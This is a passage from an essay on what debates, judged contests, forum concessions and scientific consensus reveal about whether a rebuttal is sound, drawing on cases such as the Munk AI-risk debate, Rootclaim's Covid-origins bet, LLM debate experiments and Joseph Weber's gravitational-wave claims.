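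Even a complete count would not show how many people had changed their minds. A fall from 670 supporters to 640 is a net change of 30. It could mean that 30 supporters switched and no opponents did, or that 130 supporters and 100 opponents switched, 230 people in all. In principle the number could be as high as 690, if all 330 opponents and 360 supporters switched. Munk Debates (2023) wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that is the smallest share that fits the votes.

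Vote swing also tends to favour the side that starts behind. A side with 90 per cent of the vote can gain at most 10 points but lose up to 90. Suppose a tenth of each camp at the Munk Debate switched for reasons unrelated to the arguments, perhaps because they had never been sure. The motion would then have lost 67 of its 670 supporters and gained 33 of its 330 opponents, leaving it with 636 votes, or 64 per cent. This matches the official result, so the vote gives little reason to think LeCun and Mitchell argued better. A swing of 20 points would be much harder to explain this way.

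The motion mentioned no probability or date, which made the vote harder to interpret. In von Wendt's summary, Tegmark put the risk above 10 per cent and LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably have voted either way. LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed. LeCun expected AI to surpass humans but thought people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it would stay below human level for a long time. A vote against the motion could mean agreement with either. Even von Wendt, who supported the motion and watched closely, first recorded Bengio's estimate of 10 to 50 per cent as the chance of a catastrophe, and Bengio had to explain in the comments that it was the chance of superhuman AI.

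A different audience may also reach a different verdict on the same speeches. A writer for VICE attended another debate on AI, where the final vote in the hall was 59 per cent for the sceptics' motion and 30 per cent against. Online, the final vote was 60 per cent against. The online vote was small, with only 57 people in favour, but it would have reversed the result.

A survey that follows individual listeners can avoid some of these problems. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a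 Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the audience before and after the event. Listeners chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if outsiders largely leave AI companies alone.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Kestin and Soares matched each listener's two answers and found that 29 listeners moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The table breaks these numbers down by how much listeners had already heard about the subject. It leaves out one listener who had heard nothing and moved up.

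| Familiarity before the event | Listeners | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Expert level (by their own description) | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. But only two experts changed their estimates, and the other eight may have heard Soares's case before. The newcomers, who also gained the most confidence in their estimates, heard a practised speaker and no opposing debater, so they would probably have moved towards his view whether or not he was right.

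Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. It compares the hypothesis that 29 in every 35 people who change their estimates will raise them with the hypothesis that they are equally likely to raise or lower them. The ratio is strong evidence that the event raised people's estimates, but it isn't evidence about AI or about whether the higher estimates are better.

### Appointed judges

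Rootclaim, an organisation backed by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes probability estimates on disputed events, such as chemical attacks in Syria. It concluded that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions against anyone who would debate them on video before judges both sides accepted. *Practically-A-Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Peter Miller, who was not a public figure, took up the offer after Wilf discussed Covid-19 in the blog's comments. Miller argued for zoonosis, the view that the virus spread naturally from animals to people.

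Rootclaim required both sides to put their money in escrow before the challenge began. The sides agreed on two judges, who could each choose zoonosis, a lab leak or "undecided". The debate had three rounds, including one on the genetic evidence. Ten days before each round, the debaters shared their slides and the judges sent written questions, and the debaters replied before the round began. Each round had long opening statements, followed by shorter exchanges and more questions from the judges. At the Munk Debate, by comparison, each speaker had six minutes to open, a brief rebuttal and a share of a 40-minute discussion.

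The judges decided for zoonosis, and Miller won the bet. Rootclaim did not accept that this settled where the virus came from. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blames the way the judges handled the numbers. He writes that Rootclaim had tried to state the case for zoonosis as strongly as possible, so it never claimed that any evidence would be extremely improbable if zoonosis were true, while Miller gave extreme numbers against a lab leak. When the judges could not tell who was right, they ended up with "some average of the two", and Miller's extreme numbers dominated the result.

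An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose each side has one piece of evidence, and the two are equally strong. Rootclaim gives the first a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a lab leak, and Miller says it favours neither side, a ratio of 1. Miller gives the second a ratio of 1,000 in favour of zoonosis, and Rootclaim says it favours neither side. A judge who can't decide between them multiplies each pair of numbers and takes the square root, which gives about 3.2 for a lab leak and 32 for zoonosis. The judge therefore favours zoonosis by 10 to 1, even though the evidence is evenly balanced.

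Wilf's complaint is an undercutting objection, so even if it is correct, it gives no reason to believe in a lab leak. The mistake he describes is a real danger with any unsure judge. However, he was on the losing side, and he concedes that the judges did not find Rootclaim's numbers convincing after three rounds. Rootclaim could also have asked beforehand for a rule for handling numbers the judges couldn't assess. Some readers made the opposite mistake and held Miller's more extreme odds against him. *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* reports that Miller had not meant those odds seriously, and its author takes the blame for presenting them misleadingly.

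The case for taking the verdict seriously is that Rootclaim proposed the contest, approved the judges and staked its own money. Each side had a strong reason to present its best evidence and find the weak points in the other's. The judges had much more time than an audience gets, and could say they were undecided.

How much the verdict should change anyone else's mind depends on how reliable the judges were. Suppose that each would pick the right side in 80 per cent of disputes like this one. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio for two votes on the same side is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2), or 16. But they heard the same speakers, so a gap in Rootclaim's presentation would mislead both. If the two always make the same mistakes, the second vote adds nothing and the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A reader who started with even odds would end up at 94 per cent for zoonosis if the errors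 are independent and 80 per cent if they are identical. Either update is worthwhile, but someone who knew the scientific literature well might already have taken most of the same evidence into account. The debate settled who got the money, but *Evidence and Echoes*, a Harvard teaching case on a controversy that by then had lasted more than five years, describes the true origin of the virus as still unknown.

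### The opponent as judge

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, the person whose view is challenged decides whether a rebuttal has succeeded. Someone posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning, accepts that it may be wrong, and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds with the Greek letter delta and explains how and why the view changed. Moderators enforce these rules.

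*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) covers about 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015. About 70 per cent of those with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the original poster ended without a delta. These posters had volunteered to reconsider, so people defending a published claim would probably change their minds less often.

Challengers who succeeded usually did so quickly. Those who had some back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to win a delta, but only one of the roughly 3,000 challengers who replied five times won one, and none of the 129 who replied more often did. When at least ten people took part, the first two challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. This pattern also held for people using the forum for the first time, so experience doesn't explain it. Later challengers may have been repeating points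 that someone else had already received credit for.

Tan and colleagues also compared pairs of similarly worded replies to the same post, only one of which had won a delta. The longer reply had won about 60 per cent of the time. Successful replies also included more links, used calmer language and shared fewer content words with the original post. This may be because they brought in new information. The researchers do not claim that any of these features caused the success.

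A delta is a concession, and the explanation that comes with it often shows which argument persuaded the poster, which an audience vote doesn't show. But a poster may award a delta for a small qualification or a complete change of mind, and a false objection can earn one if the poster doesn't notice the error. The 70 per cent of discussions that ended without a delta are even harder to interpret, because the challengers may have had bad arguments or the poster may have ignored good ones.

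### Whether persuading a judge tracks the truth

To find out whether debates help judges reach the truth, researchers need questions with known answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model could read the story, and each argued for a different answer. The judge, either a person or another language model, saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. Other judges saw arguments from only one model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, or saw no arguments at all. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would give about 50.

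| | No help | One advocate | Two opposing debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language-model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two debaters have ratings *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, the first should win a share of

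1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

of their debates, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent. Each debater received one rating for arguing for correct answers and another for arguing for wrong ones. The first was higher, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. Language-model judges therefore became more accurate as the debaters improved. When the judge heard only one advocate, the opposite happened, and a more persuasive advocate made the judge less accurate.

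In this experiment, skilled debating helped judges find the right answer because both sides were skilled and one of them was right. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The story contained the answer, and the researchers used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. A tool marked which quotations came from the story, and both debaters had the same word limit. In the dispute about Covid-19, no document contains the answer, and a judge can't check most of the evidence by searching for a quotation.

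A later experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive (2025)*, measured which answers language models favoured on subjective questions, then had them argue for or against those answers. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they already favoured. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the result connects persuasiveness with sincerity more than with truth. LeCun and Bengio may both have been entirely sincere, and a debater can sincerely favour a wrong answer.

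Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied persuasion without an opponent. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the policies and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

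Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across the 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

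Accuracy didn't help much because listeners could rarely tell when a claim was false. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. These correlations don't prove that adding more claims will persuade more people, and the coached debaters made 54 per cent more claims than before without becoming clearly more persuasive. The study also doesn't show that the AI led people to wrong conclusions, because the policies have no agreed right answer. But it gives a good reason not to trust an audience's verdict on a speech full of unchecked claims.

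When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A vote taken at the end of a debate may therefore record opinions that many listeners won't hold for long.

### What to agree before the debate

The museum should first agree with Lund and Croft on the question to be debated. "The bridge already stood in 900" is a good motion because both accept the wording and it includes a date. The museum should hold a separate vote on whether Lund's radiocarbon date supports that claim. Organisers of a debate on AI could replace "poses an existential threat" with "has at least a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100". Better still, they could ask people how likely they think extinction from AI is by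 that date, which would also show smaller changes of mind.

The judges should have no stake in the answer and enough training to follow the evidence. In this case, at least one should be able to read a tree-ring report. Three judges are better than two because one eccentric judge can't prevent a majority. The museum should also set a deadline for choosing them and name someone who will choose if the debaters can't agree. When Wilf accepted a similar challenge from Steve Kirsch, an opponent of Covid-19 vaccines, they spent a year trying to select judges. If there is time, the museum could test the candidates on an old dispute whose answer is now known. Khan and colleagues screened their judges by how well the judges explained their decisions and how often they agreed with one another, but judges who agree can all be wrong.

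Lund and Croft should exchange their sources at least ten days before the debate, and each should have the same number of words. Someone other than the judges should check the quotations and figures and announce any errors before the vote. Without these rules, whoever can make the most claims in the time available will have the advantage.

Each judge should write down a probability before the debate and another after it, with a likelihood ratio and a reason for every important piece of evidence. If a judge can't tell which side's ratio is right, the rules should require the judge to use their own estimate, or a ratio of 1 if they have no basis for an estimate. Averaging the two sides' ratios would give both debaters a reason to exaggerate.

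Audience members can vote in the hall before and after the debate, using numbered cards so the museum can match each person's two votes. The museum should publish the share of people on each side who switched, and how many people didn't vote the second time. It could also write to audience members six months later to ask for their view again. If the museum wants to know whether the debate informed people, it should also ask a few factual questions, such as whether the heart of an oak is older than its bark.

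Finally, Lund and Croft should each say in advance how much a verdict against them would change their view, as opponents do in an adversarial collaboration. Lund may say it wouldn't change hers at all, because she knows the evidence better than the judges will. That may be reasonable, but the audience should hear it before the debate starts.

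## How scientific disputes end while some opponents hold out

Most scientific disputes end without a vote or a judge, when researchers stop arguing about a question and start building on one of the answers, often while a few colleagues still reject it. An outsider who sees broad agreement and a few dissenters has to work out whether good arguments produced the agreement.

### How controversies close

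In an essay in Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific Controversies* (1987), the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguishes three ways a controversy can end. Researchers may come to agree because of the evidence and arguments. They may stop because of something else, such as pressure from an authority. Or they may lose interest, move to other topics or die. McMullin calls only the second "closure", but Beauchamp's *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) uses the word for the end of any controversy, including one that stops short of the truth. Beauchamp lists closure by sound argument, consensus, a procedure such as a vote, negotiation and the controversy's natural death.

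The end of a dispute shows that a rebuttal was good only when argument and evidence brought it about. One of the book's cases is the classification of homosexuality as a disease. In 1973 the board of the American Psychiatric Association removed it from the association's list of mental disorders, and 58 per cent of the members who voted in a referendum the next year supported the board. There were good reasons for the change, but the vote didn't add to them. Another case is workplace safety standards. Doctors and employers may agree on how many workers a chemical will harm and still disagree about how much harm to allow. Negotiation is a sensible way to end that disagreement, but it can't show how dangerous the chemical is.

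Evidence can decide a dispute without either side having been right at the start. In the 1830s the geologist Henry De la Beche reported fossil plants from Devon in rocks that he considered much older than Britain's coal. Roderick Murchison insisted that De la Beche had misread the order of the rocks. Rudwick, in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, reconstructs the argument from the geologists' letters, in places day by day. About a dozen leading geologists went through many interpretations before they agreed on a new period of the earth's history, the Devonian, which neither side had proposed at the start. A couple of marginal figures held out, and they also disagreed with each other.

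### Joseph Weber's gravitational waves

In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. His detectors were large aluminium bars, which a passing wave should cause to vibrate very slightly. Heat and other disturbances also make the bars vibrate, so Weber set up two bars far apart and counted the moments when both vibrated at once. According to Inside Science, physicists paid attention, but some doubted that he had detected the waves. One of them, Richard Garwin of IBM, built a similar detector. In six months it registered a single pulse, which was probably noise.

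In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Franklin (2010) describes how physicists came to reject Weber's claim to have detected gravity waves. Weber reported waves at about a thousand times the rate that calculations from general relativity implied. Six other experiments found none.

As with the two judges in the Covid-19 debate, six failures are weaker evidence if they could share a cause. Suppose each detector had an even chance of missing waves like those Weber reported. The chance that all six would miss them is 1 in 64 if their errors were independent, but 1 in 2 if a single mistake would make them all fail.

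If Weber's critics had all made the same mistake, it was most likely in their analysis. They used a "linear" procedure to pick pulses out of the noise, while Weber preferred a "nonlinear" one. So they also ran his procedure on their own data, and still found nothing. They exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's results. They calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy, which the linear procedure picked up. Neither Weber nor his critics could detect such pulses with his procedure.

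Weber replied that one strong pulse could push the nonlinear output over the detection threshold several times, producing a larger signal. James Levine, one of the critics, pointed out that noise would multiply in the same way. Weber admitted that the linear procedure was better at finding short pulses, and concluded that the waves must come in longer pulses than anyone expected. But Ronald Drever, who led a group in Glasgow, had already looked for longer pulses and found none. Weber had also suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the metal, which would make his bars more sensitive than the calculations implied. Drever's group tested this for two months by feeding in pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable.

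Weber's own work also contained errors. He admitted that a programming mistake had created false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data had been recorded four hours apart, although a gravitational wave would cross the earth in a fraction of a second. His early results had gained credibility from a 24-hour cycle, which suggested that the waves came from the centre of the galaxy. That cycle later disappeared, and it had never fitted the theory. The earth does not block gravitational waves, so the cycle should have lasted 12 hours.

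The critics also suspected that Weber had adjusted his threshold until he got the result he wanted. Garwin and Levine showed with a computer simulation that doing so could produce a signal from pure noise. If an experimenter tries 20 independent settings, each with a 5 per cent chance of giving a positive result by accident, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. Different thresholds applied to the same data are not fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the experimenter could still easily be misled.

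By 1975 physicists agreed that Weber had not established his claim. He published a detailed defence in 1976, reporting that at every threshold he tried, he found more coincidences than chance would produce. The excess was 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold and more than 4 at some higher ones. In a 1977 letter to *Nature*, he described his precautions against bias, which included withdrawing from direct work on the data in 1972. Nobody tried to answer the argument about thresholds, and other physicists rarely cited either publication. The sociologist Collins, who began interviewing the scientists in 1972, writes in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011) that Weber, who died in 2000, never changed his mind.

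In 2015 the American LIGO detectors detected gravitational waves for the first time. This confirmed Einstein's prediction but not Weber's claim, because the waves were much too weak for his bars to pick up.

### Whether anyone could recognise a good detector

Collins has argued that no neutral test could have settled the dispute. To tell whether a detector was good, physicists needed to know whether there were gravitational waves for it to register. In 1972 nobody knew whether any were strong enough to detect, and the obvious way to find out was to use a good detector. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten places him in a school of sociologists who study social influences on true beliefs as well as false ones. When Collins asked physicists why they trusted one experiment over another, their reasons included the experimenter's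 personality, employer and nationality.

Franklin thinks calibration and the other checks decided the matter. A physicist needs no knowledge of waves from space to feed a known pulse into a bar and see whether the detector registers it. If the detector picks up such pulses but finds no waves, that is a reason to think no waves of that strength arrived.

Collins replies that calibration did not have to break the circle, because someone could argue that the artificial pulse doesn't act on the bar as a gravitational wave would. Weber accepted the calibration with electrical pulses, but Collins thinks Weber could have supported his case for longer by refusing it. Weber could also have rejected tests that used the gravitational pull of moving weights, since that pull is not a wave either.

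This would have been an undercutting objection to the critics' results, and Collins is right that no experiment can rule out every objection of this kind. But Weber would have had to explain why his bars responded to waves and not to a push of the same energy, and why the critics' bars, which were much like his, responded to neither the waves nor whatever else he was detecting. The critics, by contrast, could explain all his results as noise and mistakes in the analysis. Collins also denies saying that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible, so he and Franklin can both accept that the critics had the better case and that it did not force Weber to agree.

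The physicists' silence after 1976 is harder to interpret. Franklin takes it to show that Weber had lost all credibility on gravitational waves, but it doesn't show that his new argument was wrong. Franklin notes that other experimenters could hardly have tested the argument on their own detectors, because a detector that finds nothing will find nothing at any threshold. Perhaps the only way to check it was to let another physicist reanalyse Weber's data.

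Physicists did not fall completely silent, however. In 1978 Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp published a final negative result. They thought the question had been settled long before, but they published because their experiment was as similar to Weber's as they could make it. They analysed their data with both a linear procedure and a close approximation to Weber's, and found no sign of waves. Physicists had stopped discussing Weber's old claim, but they did not dismiss everything he wrote. When he made a startling proposal about neutrinos (particles that rarely interact with matter) in 1984, they criticised it and did experiments on it.

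### Whether opponents convert or die

Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If this is how science usually works, scientists' later agreement is weak evidence that anyone answered the opponents' arguments, because the younger scientists may have just learned the new theory as students.

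Planck's own experience is a poor example of a theory winning acceptance only as its opponents die. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on the second law of thermodynamics, but Peter Messeri, in a 1988 study of how geologists accepted plate tectonics, notes that this work seems to have been generally accepted in little more than ten years. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped to persuade physicists, was 14 years older than Planck. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) points out that established physicists also soon took quantum theory seriously, because a surprising experimental result had made it necessary.

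The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that most scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. Joseph Priestley rejected the oxygen theory of combustion until he died, but once Antoine Lavoisier had a version that explained the main observations, other chemists accepted it within years.

The faster a theory gains support, the more of that support must come from scientists who changed their minds. If scientists' careers last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, only about a quarter of them are replaced by newcomers in a decade. If support for a theory rises from almost nothing to 90 per cent in that time, newcomers can account for at most 25 percentage points of the rise, and at least 65 points must come from scientists who were already working.

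In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's saying that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. They compared British scientists' ages in 1859, when Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, with how soon they accepted evolution. Accounts of the study differ on the sample size, but Hektoen International gives it as 78. Among the large majority who accepted evolution by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so. The few who held out longer were almost ten years older on average. So Planck was partly right about the last opponents, but most of the scientists accepted evolution while those opponents were still alive.

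The study does not show what persuaded the majority. Some may have followed colleagues they respected. Accepting evolution also did not mean accepting all of Darwin's argument, since many biologists who believed in evolution doubted for decades that natural selection was its main cause.

Messeri found the opposite of Planck's pattern in the early reception of plate tectonics, the theory that large plates of the earth's crust move slowly over the layer beneath. He went through the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to see when each began working on the assumption that continents move. Those who had done so by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. The difference shrank and then reversed after 1966, when new evidence from the ocean floor and earthquakes made the theory respectable. Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unpopular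 theory can damage a career, and senior scientists can take that risk more safely. If he is right, a young scientist's silence about an unpopular idea is weak evidence that they reject it.

The theories of oxygen, evolution and plate tectonics were all accepted. Looking only at successful theories could make scientists seem more open to persuasion than they are, because the sample leaves out any good theory that senior scientists managed to suppress.

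Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when an eminent scientist dies. They identified 452 leading American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in their last five years, a computer program found other papers on closely related topics. Each group of related papers counted as a subfield, for a total of 3,076. The researchers compared these with 31,142 similar subfields around leading scientists who were still alive, because the number of papers on a narrow topic tends to rise and then fall whether or not anyone dies.

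After the death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, though that estimate is imprecise. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and worked on the subfield's central topics, but drew on different earlier research. The number of their papers that later ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

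Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure at all. The eminent scientists do not seem to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. After a scientist's death, however, fewer outsiders entered fields where the scientist's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants. They didn't examine whether the dead scientists had been wrong, or whether their former opponents or collaborators had changed their views, so the results don't test Planck's claim, though they are often taken to confirm it. MIT News' *New science blooms after star researchers die, study finds* quotes Azoulay: "the conclusion of this paper is not that stars are bad". He also distinguishes the everyday research he studied from the kind of revolution Planck had in mind. The study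 does suggest that an eminent scientist's field can look more united than it would if outsiders felt free to enter, so a lack of published dissent in such a field is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

### When expert agreement is evidence

In the 1920s, almost all geologists mistakenly rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. They correctly objected that he had no plausible account of what could push a continent through the ocean floor. This weakened part of his case, but it did not show that continents had stayed in place, and he had other evidence that they had moved.

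The philosopher Miriam Solomon uses this dispute in *Social Empiricism* (2001) to explain when dissent is reasonable. On her view, scientists should keep working on competing theories as long as each accounts for some evidence that its rivals can't. The whole community should adopt a theory only when it has all the successes. Continental drift explained why coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic match, so the agreement against it came too early. Weber's claim had no such success by 1975, because the daily cycle had disappeared. Solomon accepts that ambition, loyalty and other non-scientific motives affect which theory a scientist chooses, but she asks that these motives not all favour one side while the evidence is divided.

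Helen Longino's *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) sets four conditions for how a community should handle criticism: critics need recognised places to publish, the community has to change its views in response to criticism over time, members need some shared standards, and they should judge an argument by its content, not its author's rank. The second condition is the hardest to check, because a journal can print a critic's letter that everyone then ignores. Physicists met this condition when they ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data, but less clearly when they left his 1976 defence unanswered.

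Companies and campaigners can exploit Longino's conditions by repeatedly publishing weak criticisms, then complaining that scientists have ignored some of them. Slob's requirement that critics justify their continued resistance after receiving good answers would help prevent this.

Boaz Miller, in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), asks what best explains why experts agree. They might agree by luck, or because they share a bias or a financial interest. Miller thinks shared knowledge is the best explanation if the experts use the same standards of evidence, mean the same things by their terms, have several kinds of evidence for their view, and come from varied backgrounds. Physicists in the United States, Britain and Germany looked for Weber's waves without finding them, and calculations from general relativity gave a separate reason for doubt. Most of the experiments used bars like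 Weber's, so they were less varied than they might have been.

None of these conditions guarantees that a consensus is right, but a non-expert can turn them into questions about a field.

- **What exactly do the experts agree on?** Physicists agreed in 1975 that Weber had not shown he had detected gravitational waves. They did not agree that there were none.
- **Has anyone answered the dissenter's best argument?** A good answer names the argument and gives data or reasons. A statement that the field has moved on is not an answer. It is also worth checking whether the dissenter has replied.
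- **Did the critics try the dissenter's own method?** If they did and it still failed, the dissenter can't easily blame the difference in method.
- **Does the minority view explain something that the majority view doesn't?** The dissenter should be able to name it, and a specialist on the other side should be able to say whether it is real.
- **How many independent kinds of evidence are there?** Ten papers that analyse the same data set may all contain the same error.
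- **What would it cost a specialist to disagree?** Signs of trouble include a small group that controls both the grants and the main journals, or critics who speak up only after they retire.

A non-expert can find answers to some of these questions in review articles and published exchanges of letters, and a specialist in a neighbouring field may be able to help with the rest. If the answers are bad, the majority may still be right, but a non-expert can't learn much from their agreement. If twenty handbooks date Lund's bridge to after 900 and all of them cite Croft's chapter, the museum curator has found only one expert opinion. She needs to read the chapter to see what evidence he gives.

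## What an opponent's refusal to concede shows

Suppose the curator reads Croft's chapter and finds his point about the heart of the trunk fairly convincing. Then she learns that Lund has answered it in print and still disagrees. Lund knows the excavation better than anyone, so her refusal might mean that Croft has missed something. But few people concede in public even when they should, so it might also mean very little. How much the curator should change her mind depends on how often someone like Lund concedes to a good rebuttal and how often to a bad one.

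### What the numbers look like

A rebuttal is sound, as the term is used here, if its premises are true and it weakens its target as much as its author claims. Suppose the curator thinks Croft's rebuttal is 60 per cent likely to be sound, and assumes that authors in Lund's position concede to 20 per cent of sound rebuttals and 2 per cent of unsound ones. They then refuse to concede to 80 per cent of sound rebuttals and 98 per cent of unsound ones, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 80/98, or about 0.82. Lund's refusal lowers the odds that Croft's rebuttal is sound from 1.5 to about 1.22, which is a probability of 55 per cent. A concession would have a likelihood ratio of 20/2, or 10, and would raise the probability to 94 per cent.

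The refusal changes so little because the curator expected it. On her assumptions, Lund had an 87 per cent chance of refusing before she wrote anything. The 20 per cent is a guess, but it isn't absurdly low. Even on r/changemyview, where people volunteer to have their views challenged, they awarded a delta, which marks a changed view, in only about 30 per cent of the busier discussions.

Different opponents give different results. In each row of the table, the curator again starts at 60 per cent.

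| Opponent | Concedes if sound | Concedes if unsound | After a refusal | After a concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom concedes | 20% | 2% | 55% | 94% |
| Concedes readily | 70% | 10% | 33% | 91% |
| Needs the critic's goodwill | 50% | 40% | 56% | 65% |
| Never concedes | 0% | 0% | 60% | – |

Lund's refusal is a good reason to doubt Croft's rebuttal if she has a record of admitting mistakes, but no reason if she has never admitted one. The third row applies to the ending in which Croft sits on the committee that funds Lund. In that case, even a concession is weak evidence. So before interpreting a refusal, the curator should look up how Lund responded the last few times someone criticised her work.

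Several independent refusals can also be stronger evidence than one. If five specialists who seldom concede had each defended the same argument independently, and all rejected Croft's rebuttal, the probability that the rebuttal is sound would fall to about 35 per cent. If four of them were Lund's former students repeating her answer, the probability would stay close to 55 per cent.

These figures are about the rebuttal, not the age of the bridge, and they apply only while the curator knows nothing about Lund's reasons. Once she has read the reply and checked the field notebook, she should judge Croft's rebuttal by what she found. Lowering her estimate again because Lund refused to concede would count much of the same evidence twice.

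### Whether equally able opponents should move

A separate question for Lund and Croft is whether either should become less confident on learning that the other disagrees. Philosophers mostly discuss this for epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to judge a question correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), this likelihood depends on factors such as ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, attention and bias. Peers can differ on each of these as long as the differences cancel out.

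Conciliationists think that peers who disagree should move towards each other. Their best-known example, from the philosopher David Christensen, is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out what each diner owes. One is confident it is $43 and the other $45. It seems clear that both should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. The strictest version is the Equal Weight View. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, if one peer gives a claim a probability of 70 per cent and the other gives it 30, both should move to 50. To dismiss the other's answer, each needs a reason independent of their own calculation, such as that the friend has had too much to drink.

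Giving one's own answer extra weight would also lead people to conclude that they are more reliable than those they disagree with, even if nobody had checked any answers. Suppose one of the friends is 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would believe that she had been right about 70 times and her friend at most 30 times, and so that she is much better at arithmetic.

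Steadfast theorists deny that disagreement alone requires anyone to change their mind. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's strong disagreement is not in itself a reason to change position. Croft formed his opinion from the evidence, so adding his opinion to that evidence would count the same evidence twice. If opinions do count, Lund's and Croft's cancel out, leaving only the original evidence, and whoever judged it correctly can keep their view.

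Critics reply that an expert's assessment can itself be evidence. A jury that has seen the forensic evidence still learns something when a forensic scientist says that it points to the defendant. Kelly's argument also implies, oddly, that the friend who happened to calculate the restaurant bill correctly could ignore the other's answer. Kelly has since accepted that people should adjust their views somewhat in response to a peer's opinion, but he still rejects the Equal Weight View. He imagines two people whose shared evidence supports 30 per cent confidence in a hypothesis. Both misjudge it, one arriving at 70 per cent and the other at 90. Splitting the difference would put them both at 80, and he finds it implausible that this would make 80 reasonable.

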